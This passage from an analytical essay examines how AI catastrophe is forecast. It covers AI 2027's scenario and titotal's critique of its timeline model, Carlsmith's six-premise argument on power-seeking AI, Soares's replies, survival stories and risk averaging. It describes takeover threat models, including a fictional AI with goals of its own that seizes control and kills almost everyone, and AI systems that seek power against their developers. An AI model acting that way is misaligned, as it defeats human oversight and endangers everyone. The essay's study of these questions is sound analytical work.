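The first three groups deal well with the problem of unreliable forecasts, because people who put the risk at 0.01% and people who put it at 10% could both support them. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which rejects the essay's picture of AI, says the essay's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

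The fourth group is harder to defend. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, yet recommends pursuing them cautiously, while being ready to change course. By the paper's own standard, a robust policy should do no harm if the paper is wrong about AI, and this one might do a great deal. Changing course would also be difficult, because no government can take back a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that restrictions fail the same test, since restrictions concentrate power if AI is normal. That is a fair point, but each policy then does harm in one of the futures, so choosing between them requires some view of how likely those futures are.

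Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI creates dangers even its developers don't foresee, and that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. They replied that the US government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, and that this software later made online banking possible. They added that society coped with computer worms by improving its defences, without restricting access to computers.

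These precedents show that restrictions can have serious drawbacks and that defences can catch up. But the defences caught up only after a period in which, by their account, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. People could repair those websites and learn from the attacks. This kind of resilience offers much less protection against the disasters that the disputed probabilities are about, which would leave nobody alive or nobody able to put things right.

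Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, though they think governments can do so through ordinary policymaking. They accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, but expect open-weight models to catch up within months. A supporter of restrictions could agree and still favor them, because defenders could use those months to prepare.

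Narayanan (2026) said in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the idea of AI as a normal technology holds "unless and until" there is some break in the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. A government that follows his advice therefore has to decide how seriously to take that possibility before it happens, particularly when it makes decisions that can't be reversed, like the release of an open-weight model.

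## Scenarios as a way of forecasting

When people predict that AI will break the pattern of earlier technologies, critics often ask how that would happen. One way to answer is to write a scenario, which describes a sequence of events leading from the present to an outcome. The writer has to decide who does what, in which order, and why nobody stops them.

### Several futures or one best guess

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made scenarios famous around 1960 by writing out how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. No two nuclear powers had fought such a war, so he had no past cases to count. He also wanted officials to think through events they preferred to ignore. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell used the method to describe several futures for the oil market, including one with a steep rise in prices, without saying how likely each was.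 Prices did rise steeply in 1973, and by the usual account Shell coped better than its competitors because its managers had already thought about what they would do.

A planning scenario can help people prepare even if it never comes true. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, ranging from a new "AI winter" (a collapse of progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion, and suggests that officials test their policies against all of them. Its methods draw on recent projects by RAND and Shell. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends the approach as a complement to forecasting.

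The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a different kind of scenario, in April 2025. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the EA Forum, says it "represents our best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI. Unlike one of Shell's futures, a best guess can be wrong as a prediction, so readers can reasonably ask how likely the project thought the scenario was.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

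In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. OpenBrain then fully automates coding, and about a year later it has superintelligence. But its AI systems have developed goals of their own, and some employees notice warning signs. A committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and by 2030 the AI controls nearly everything and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and the safety work succeeds, although very few people may end up holding power.

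In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Eli Lifland describes how he and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*. He wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team worked forward from the present, asking at each stage what would most plausibly happen next. It also ran tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems and respond to one another's moves. According to a set of teaching notes, also called *AI 2027*, there were roughly 25 exercises, and over 100 people gave feedback. Alongside the story, the team published forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, the arrival of very capable AI, and the speed of progress after that.

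Lifland told AXRP that choosing the most likely event at every step would be "a bit degenerate", because the result would be too normal. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave such events out. Yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, there is about a 63% chance of at least one. The team tried to include some surprises, but Lifland thinks it probably included too few.

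On the largest questions, such as whether the AI would have the wrong goals and whether governments would get involved, the authors wrote what they thought most likely. For the details, they had to make specific guesses that they knew were improbable. For instance, the AI in the story comes to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalls giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

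### The case for writing every step

Lifland said that many people had talked about AI takeover in general terms, but hardly anyone had worked out what it would look like. Someone who says only that an AI "could take over" hasn't explained where it would get factories or what the Chinese government would do in the meantime, and these gaps are easy to miss.

The authors found a gap of this kind in their own thinking. They tried for a while to write a version of the good ending that would hold up even if solving the safety problem took much longer than two or three months. They failed because they could not make the necessary international politics believable. This is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to arrange, but it may also reflect what these writers believe about governments.

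A detailed story also gives critics specific claims to reject. A reader can say that China would not steal the model, or that the theft would not help it much, and anyone can later check the claims that have dates. The team ran a contest to encourage alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote good ones.

*AI 2027* also compares its project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody can predict how such a war would go, but armed forces play it out so that they will be less surprised. The comparison supports writing scenarios. But an army that plays a game many times sees how different decisions change the result, while readers of *AI 2027* see one main storyline with two endings, even though the team had run many exercises.

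### Testing policies with scenarios

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes using scenarios to test policy recommendations as well as to make predictions. It says that anyone who proposes a policy for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals would prove hard to defend this way, and that their supporters could then improve them.

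A supporter of a treaty banning the training of very large AI models who writes a scenario for it has to explain why each government signs, how inspectors find hidden computers, and what happens when one side suspects the other of cheating. If the scenario only works when a president ignores his own interests, she has found a weakness in the plan. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project website, one reader objected that leaders often act from ego or whim. Kokotajlo replied that such a step counts against a plan but doesn't rule it out, provided there is some reason to expect the president to behave that way. Another reader pointed out that every scenario assumes somebody has the authority to pause, verify or enforce, and wanted writers to say who.

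The group applied the idea in its next large scenario, which became *AI 2040*. Lifland explained that *AI 2027* predicted what governments would do, while the new scenario would show the US government acting as the group hoped. This makes the test easier to pass. It is a bad sign if a policy's own supporters can't write a believable story in which it works, but supporters who succeed may have done so by making other countries cooperative. The test would be harder if sceptics wrote those countries' moves.

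### The most likely year and the median

The first criticism of *AI 2027* as a forecast is that its authors expected events to unfold more slowly than the scenario describes. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of it happening, were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Lifland's was 2030 for the first big milestone, an AI that can do all of a top company's coding, which happens in March 2027 in the scenario.

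These numbers are consistent, as an invented forecast shows.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 8% | 59% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 79% |
| Later or never | 21% | 100% |

Here 2027 is the most likely year for the event, but there is still a 75% chance that it won't happen that year. The median is 2029.

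Scenarios with several stages also tend to reach their end too early. Suppose a scenario has two successive stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so a scenario that gives both stages their median length ends after four. But if the two lengths are independent, the median for the total is seven years, because one long stage is enough to make the whole sequence slow. Lifland's own forecasts show the same effect. In the interview, his medians for fully automated coding and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything were 2032 and 2035, three years apart, although his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

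AI 2027 gave Kokotajlo's later median in a footnote, and warned in a box that the forecast became much less certain after 2026 and that events in 2027 might go up to five times slower or faster. But far more people see a title than read a footnote, and Lifland said that readers concentrated on the date more than the team had expected. By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved to 2030, though he still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. AGI here means AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual tasks.

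### Vivid stories persuade

Lifland said the team chose a story partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to the project's success. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

Engaging writing would have attracted readers whether or not the forecast was any good. One participant in a later discussion called gripping storytelling a "symmetric weapon" because it helps false claims as well as true ones. Kokotajlo's defence is that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team decided what to include by asking what would really happen. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects propaganda, but the team's sincerity doesn't correct for a vivid story's effect on readers. People tend to find a story more believable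 as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make the whole story less likely.

### titotal's critique of the timeline model

Many readers also trusted the story because of the research published with it. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long examination of one part of that research, the model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

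The simpler version of the model uses time horizons, which the research group METR measures. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The model starts there and assumes that the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months. In roughly 45% of the simulations, each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal pointed out that infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a limited time:

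4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The effect of this assumption is easiest to see next to a steady doubling time.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about six working weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | about 131 working years | 90 months | 40 months |
| no limit | infinite | never | 45 months |

These figures leave out a further assumption, that AI speeds up AI research, which brings the dates closer still.

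titotal found it strange that the 45 months do not depend on the starting point. The horizon could begin at 15 nanoseconds and would still become infinite on the same day. The end date does depend heavily on the 10%. If each doubling were 5% shorter, the limit would be 90 months, and if it were 15% shorter, 30 months. Yet the model, which drew most of its other inputs from a range of values, used exactly 10% in every such simulation. It also gave the starting horizon no uncertainty, which matters less because that input hardly affects the end date of this curve.

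Past data could not settle which curve was right either. METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the two matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Using six different stories about the same data, titotal could predict a superhuman coder in less than a year, in ten years, or never.

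The presentation also had problems. The authors' preferred model appeared to fit a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but its simulation used dates they had chosen by judgment. A graph they shared publicly, which plotted new AI models against a rising curve, did not come from either version of the model.

### What the authors conceded

In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project accepts several of these points but rejects titotal's verdict that the model was bad. It had already made the 10% figure uncertain in an update. It apologised for the graph, in which it had itself since found an error, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

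The most important mistake concerned how much AI speeds up research. The model set research speed at 1.1 times normal at the start and 8.5 times normal when the superhuman coder arrives. To find the halfway value, the code took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives 0.87, or a total of 1.87 times normal speed. When extended back to 2022, the faulty version implied that researchers had worked at about 60% of the speed they would have reached without AI. Correcting this error delayed the median by nine months.

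The corrections, together with fixes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few by the forecasters themselves, moved the simpler model's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The median wait from publication roughly doubled, from 28 months to 55, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A 30% chance would still be alarming if the corrected model deserved trust. AI Futures Project calls such corrections normal in a young field. That may be true, but readers who took the first date seriously had no way to know that it could move so far.

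The authors now think they gave too little weight to an accelerating curve. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They add that skills such as planning and noticing mistakes help with all long tasks, so going from a 1,000-year task to a 2,000-year task should be easier than going from one minute to two. They respond to the point about 15 nanoseconds by arguing that a less capable AI should also start with a longer doubling time, which would push the end date back.

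These replies make an accelerating curve reasonable, but they don't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland tried to estimate its strength from his own sense of how much harder coding projects get as they get longer. When he compared hours with weeks, each doubling came out about 7% shorter than the one before. When he compared weeks with years, the figure was about 30%. He called this weak evidence, though substantial compared with the other evidence available.

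The authors also added a notice that the timeline forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians had been somewhat later. They explained more clearly where they had adjusted the fitted test scores, and that even their "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research.

People still disagree about whether to use such models. titotal advised against basing life decisions on them and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project replied that a student choosing whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and that ignoring the subject amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusions too confident. The law school example shows that people can't avoid having some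 view of the future, but not that a given model improves that view. One commenter said the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's were probably worse than no model at all.

### Whether the models determined the story

The authors say they mostly did not calculate the scenario from the timeline model, which would have carried the model's faults into it. Lifland told AXRP that they did copy the forecast of computing power into the scenario. For the AI's goals, they listed several possibilities and used the one they thought most likely. But they finished the timeline and takeoff forecasts late, when moving events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

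According to Kokotajlo, the team chose 2027 because it was his median in early 2024. He based that estimate on general arguments about training AI for long tasks and on a very crude early version of the model. The finished model and some new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided this would change nothing important. He says they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

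Refuting the model therefore doesn't refute the scenario, since the theft, the race with China and the decision about slowing down could all happen in 2032. But readers who believed in 2027 because of the simulations now have much less reason to. The model was never a strong independent check, because its most influential inputs were judgments by people who already thought 2027 plausible. The model and the story matched partly because both reflected the same people's views.

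### What to infer from a coherent story

A good scenario can answer someone who says that there is no way for AI to take over. If she has read *AI 2027* carefully and can't find a step that would fail, she should give up that claim. But she may find one, and a story can read smoothly while leaving out a difficulty that an engineer or a diplomat would notice immediately.

A reader can't get a probability from a scenario describing an AI catastrophe. Someone could write an equally careful scenario in which progress stalls in 2028, or in which companies fix each problem as it appears, and the existence of one scenario doesn't make the others less likely. If the reader had put the risk at 1% only because she couldn't imagine how a catastrophe would happen, it makes sense to raise that figure. How much to raise it depends on how many other paths there are to good and bad outcomes, and on how much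 each path assumes.

*Scenario forecasting workshop* describes one way to connect stories with probabilities. Participants wrote scenarios in five stages, running from the present to superintelligence, and discussed them in groups of three. They then asked what their median date for superintelligence would be if another person's scenario came true up to a certain stage, and how likely a good future or people losing control would then be. Someone who answers that her median would drop from 2045 to 2033 after the second stage has said in advance what would change her mind, and may be able to find out within a few years whether it has happened.

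## Whether many steps make an outcome unlikely

Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more likely, because a combination of events can't be more probable than any one of them. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, written while Joe Biden was US president, compares the probability that Vice President Kamala Harris will become president with the probability that Biden will lose his office and Harris will become president. The second can't be higher, because it covers only one of the ways Harris could become president.

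People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had cared about discrimination as a student. When asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. But the mistake also appeared when people saw only one of the two descriptions. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group, mostly professional analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone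 and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, and good scenario writers give such reasons at every step.

People also forget ways in which an event could happen. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that Stanford students put the chance that a random death had a natural cause at 58% on average. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%, which was closer to the true share of over 90%. But judging causes separately made the estimates for unnatural deaths less accurate. Students put these at 32% as a single category and at 53% when they judged accidents, murder and other unnatural causes separately, while the true share was under 10%.

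In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported a similar effect in experts. He had them work through scenarios for countries they studied, such as one in which Quebec left Canada. Afterwards they rated many different futures as more likely than before, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The flexible thinkers, usually the better forecasters, were the most susceptible, and the exercise tended to make their forecasts worse.

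The dispute about AI catastrophe is partly about whether the argument for expecting it is conjunctive or disjunctive. In a conjunctive argument, every step must hold. Six steps with a probability of 0.8 each give a combined probability of 0.8⁶, or 0.26, and at 0.6 each they give only 0.05. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough. Four independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.2, give a combined probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59.

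### Each step depends on the earlier ones

We can multiply the steps of a conjunctive argument only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination. According to the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. His more likely error was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an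 even chance at the fifth.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 20% chance that he is a strong campaigner, who passes each stage with a probability of 95%, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with a probability of 40%. His chance of passing the first stage is 51%. Using that figure for every stage gives him a less than 2% chance of passing all six. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chances at the six stages, given that he passed the earlier ones, are about 51%, 60%, 72%, 82%, 89% and 92%. Multiplying these gives him about a 15% chance of passing all six.

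Yudkowsky named the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that people avoid probabilities that sound overconfident, so anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He called the method "a doomed methodology" and recommended never using it.

That goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. The method fails when people forget to update on the earlier steps, or treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. People can also make the reverse mistake. In *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, van Gelder (2016) connected Yudkowsky's point with the finding that people fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. That habit would be sensible if the steps in most everyday chains shared a cause, like the candidate's strength, but it causes errors when the steps are independent.

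### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to divide AI catastrophe into steps. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. The first column of figures below gives his probability for each premise, assuming that the earlier premises are true. The other two columns are calculated from these probabilities.

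| Premise | Probability | All premises so far | Catastrophe avoided here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
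| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He gives the fourth premise 65%, although he expects companies to have strong reasons to avoid such expensive failures. If the second and third premises are true, dangerous systems will be tempting to use and easier to build than safe ones, and some developers will be less careful than others. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because losing $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very different from losing control of the world, and people might act after seeing damage on that scale.

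He discussed several ways the calculation could mislead. When judging a later premise, a reader may find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones are true. Extra premises also tend to lower the result, because people rarely give any premise a probability close to 100%. The conclusion could also be true when a premise is false, for example if someone builds dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore treated the product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. But readers can miss how much an argument assumes when it has very few premises, and he also felt that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong.

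When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He did not give new figures for the premises, but modest changes would be enough to double the total. If the first five rose to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the result would be just over 10%. None of these changes is more than 12 percentage points, so someone who looked at them one at a time might hardly notice that he had changed his mind.

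### Soares's objection and Carlsmith's answer

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argued that multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces answers that are much too low. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspected that it was mostly a result of the method.

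Carlsmith had tried a version with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the result was again about 5%. This is weak evidence against the suspicion, because he already knew his first result and had tried to keep the new figures consistent with it.

Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy. But doubling the number of steps lowered his answer by only eight percentage points, and his six-step answer is still more than thirteen times Carlsmith's. Most of their disagreement must therefore come from their views about AI and governments. For example, Soares expected the world to waste any warning, as he thought it had with Covid-19, while Carlsmith thought that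 an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

In his replies in the same exchange, Carlsmith also defends the use of several steps. He thinks each argument has a "true conjunctiveness" that a good formulation should capture. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, we should multiply the probabilities. If a shared cause links the steps, he would make that cause a premise. In Silver's case, we could first estimate how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then how likely he was to win with or without that skill.

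For AI, Carlsmith suggested a few possible shared causes, including a sudden jump in AI capability and institutions that are generally unable to cope. He saw no such link between how hard AI is to control and how soon powerful AI arrives. He also thought that almost any scenario for this kind of catastrophe needs most of his premises, since people must build a system before they can lose control of it. There are still other ways to divide the argument into premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides a closely related argument differently and includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training.

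A necessary step can happen in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people through any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If so, that step is likely even if each advantage is uncertain. But it is only one step, and the argument also depends on the AI being hostile and on nobody stopping it.

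### Whether survival is the side with many steps

Soares also thinks Carlsmith attached the list of necessary conditions to the wrong outcome. In a later post under his forum username, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He listed more than a dozen things that he thought had to go right to avoid ruin, and he thought a single failure would be enough to cause it. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time and a workable plan, researchers need to see every lethal problem far enough in advance, and managers have to tell real solutions from false ones under pressure. Governments also must not get in the way, and nobody can leak the technology.

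Soares recognised that this could be the same fallacy in reverse. If humanity is competent enough to solve one of these problems, it is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. With ten tasks at 60% each, that product is only 0.6%. But if there is a 20% chance that institutions are good enough to have a 95% chance of success at each task, the chance of survival is at least 12%, and adding a few more tasks will not lower it much. Soares accepted this but thought such competence unlikely, again citing Covid-19.

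Listing more ways a disaster could happen can exaggerate the danger. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* compares this error to Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which breaking an outcome into more required steps can make a danger look less likely than it is. Suppose a disaster could come about in twenty independent ways, each with a true probability of 0.5%. The overall risk is about 10%. If we overestimate each probability by 2.5 percentage points, at 3%, we get an overall risk of about 46%.

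Another problem with Soares's list is that some items can replace others. He acknowledges that a very good technical solution might make good coordination unnecessary. In a comment on the post, titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timeline model, objected that Soares had also left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If it might fail, people could survive without getting everything on the list right.

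### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival. The three philosophers say that when people read a story about destruction, their natural reaction is to call it speculative, and that stories about survival may be just as speculative once someone spells them out. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
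- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

They find difficulties in each. Scientific progress and investment make a permanent technical barrier look unlikely, and a ban would require rivals to give up benefits that each wants. AI systems may compete with people for resources. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks accumulate. With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is about 37%.

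To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely each story is to succeed if the earlier ones have failed. Giving each of the four stories a 10% chance results in a 66% chance of destruction, while giving each 90% results in a chance of one in ten thousand. Another person might give 10% to the technical plateau, 20% to a ban, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight, for a risk of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful would still need to be at least 75% confident that either alignment or oversight would succeed to put the risk no higher than 5%.

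The results vary so much because small disagreements multiply. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The preprint wrongly applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and so differ by a factor of about three. A range of 5% to 25% for each story gives a risk between 32% and 81%, though the preprint gives the lower figure as 24%.

This approach requires optimists to say which route to survival they are relying on, but it doesn't give survival the structure Soares had in mind. Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so destruction still requires all four to fail. If each story has an even chance, the probability of destruction is 1 in 2⁴, or 6.25%, which is the drift towards low numbers that Soares warned about. Cappelen and colleagues' approach gives a high risk only for people who are pessimistic about most of the stories.

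### Making the two framings agree

"Everyone dies" and "someone survives" are opposites, so one person's probabilities for them must add up to 100%. If catastrophe requires A, B and C, avoiding it requires only that at least one of them is false. The last column of Carlsmith's table adds up to 94.9%, and the 5.1% chance of catastrophe accounts for the rest.

We can roughly express Carlsmith's numbers as survival stories. There is a 48% chance that at least one of the first two premises fails, which covers both plateaus. If both hold, there is a 60% chance that the third fails, which corresponds to alignment. If all three hold, there is a 74% chance that the fourth or fifth fails, because people prevent or contain the damage. The chance that all of these protections fail is 0.52 × 0.40 × 0.26, or 5.4%, the same as his figure before he factors in the last premise.

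The match is loose because the two arguments cover different periods. Carlsmith's first premise fails if the technology arrives in 2071, but Cappelen and colleagues count a plateau as survival only if it lasts for thousands of years. If we treat the technology's arrival as certain and keep Carlsmith's other numbers, his estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. He expected later dates to raise the risk, and the other premises might change too.

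Soares's version is harder to reconcile because it divides the possibilities differently. As an illustration, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years of preparation, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If a cautious person gives these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of all three is 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three, and he didn't think it did.

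We can add that missing number. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold, and has a probability of s if at least one fails. The total chance of survival is then

0.225 + 0.775 × s.

To reach Carlsmith's original 95%, s has to be about 94%, while the 23% that Soares's three premises imply requires it to be below 1%. Someone who starts with these conditions must believe that humanity would almost always get by when at least one of them fails if she is to agree with Carlsmith, and almost never if she is to agree with Soares. If neither seems right, she should change one of her earlier answers, and she now has a specific disagreement that she can discuss with either man.

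### The average risk and the typical risk

So far each step has had a single probability. In a 2022 essay, Alex Bates argued that this leaves out something important when people are very unsure about the steps. In an invented example with three steps, the true probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and we don't know which.

| Steps with a probability of 90% | How likely this case is | Risk in this case |
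|---|---|---|
| three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| one | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| none | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same as if we had used 50% for every step. But there is an even chance that the actual risk is below 1%. The average is high mainly because of the one case in eight where every step is dangerous.

Bates applied this idea to survey answers about steps like Carlsmith's, combining the answers into many artificial forecasts. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was below 1% in about 33% of these forecasts and above 35% in about 8%. He summarised the whole set as a best estimate of about 1.6%.

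That figure is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, we turn each probability into odds, average the logarithms of the odds and turn the result back into a probability. In the example above, this gives 3.2%. Critics argued that Bates should have used the ordinary average of his forecasts, which was 9.65%, six times his headline figure.

One of them gave the example of a bet that we have either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, with both cases equally likely. We gain $80 if we win and lose $20 if we don't. The ordinary average of the two chances is 25%, which gives the bet an expected gain of $5. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives a chance of about 9%, and anyone who relied on that figure would turn down a good bet.

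Bates's method had some support from research on combining experts' forecasts, which often favours the geometric mean of odds. Experts who answer the same question are all estimating one probability, and an extreme answer may be a mistake. His critic accepted this and suggested using the geometric mean to combine people's answers about each step, then the ordinary average across the remaining uncertainty. Bates replied that he saw no principled reason to prefer either summary for his purpose, and that he cared much more about the full spread of results.

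The critics have the better argument about which average to use if the number is to guide a bet or a policy. Bates's artificial forecasts also describe disagreement among the people who answered, so they don't show how often different worlds would occur. And if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next, combining different people's answers hides that link.

The spread can still matter to someone deciding what to fund, but only if she knows what causes it. His critic pointed out that we can describe the same 10% risk in many ways, such as an even chance that the risk is 9.9% or 10.1%, or a 10% chance of near-certain disaster and a 90% chance of almost no risk. If the safe and dangerous worlds differ in how hard AI is to control, a funder can't change which one she lives in, and her money may do little good at either extreme. She may be able to change it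 if the difference is how careful companies will be.

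## What analogies can show

Someone who gives a probability for each step of an argument about AI needs a basis for those numbers. Nobody has trained a superintelligence yet, so people often judge whether one would want what its developers intended by analogy with something more familiar, such as natural selection, a child or a pet chimpanzee. These analogies suggest different answers, so we need a way to tell which to trust.

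### A standard for arguments by analogy

An argument by analogy starts from two things that are alike in known ways. One of them has a further feature, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that those planets might also be inhabited.

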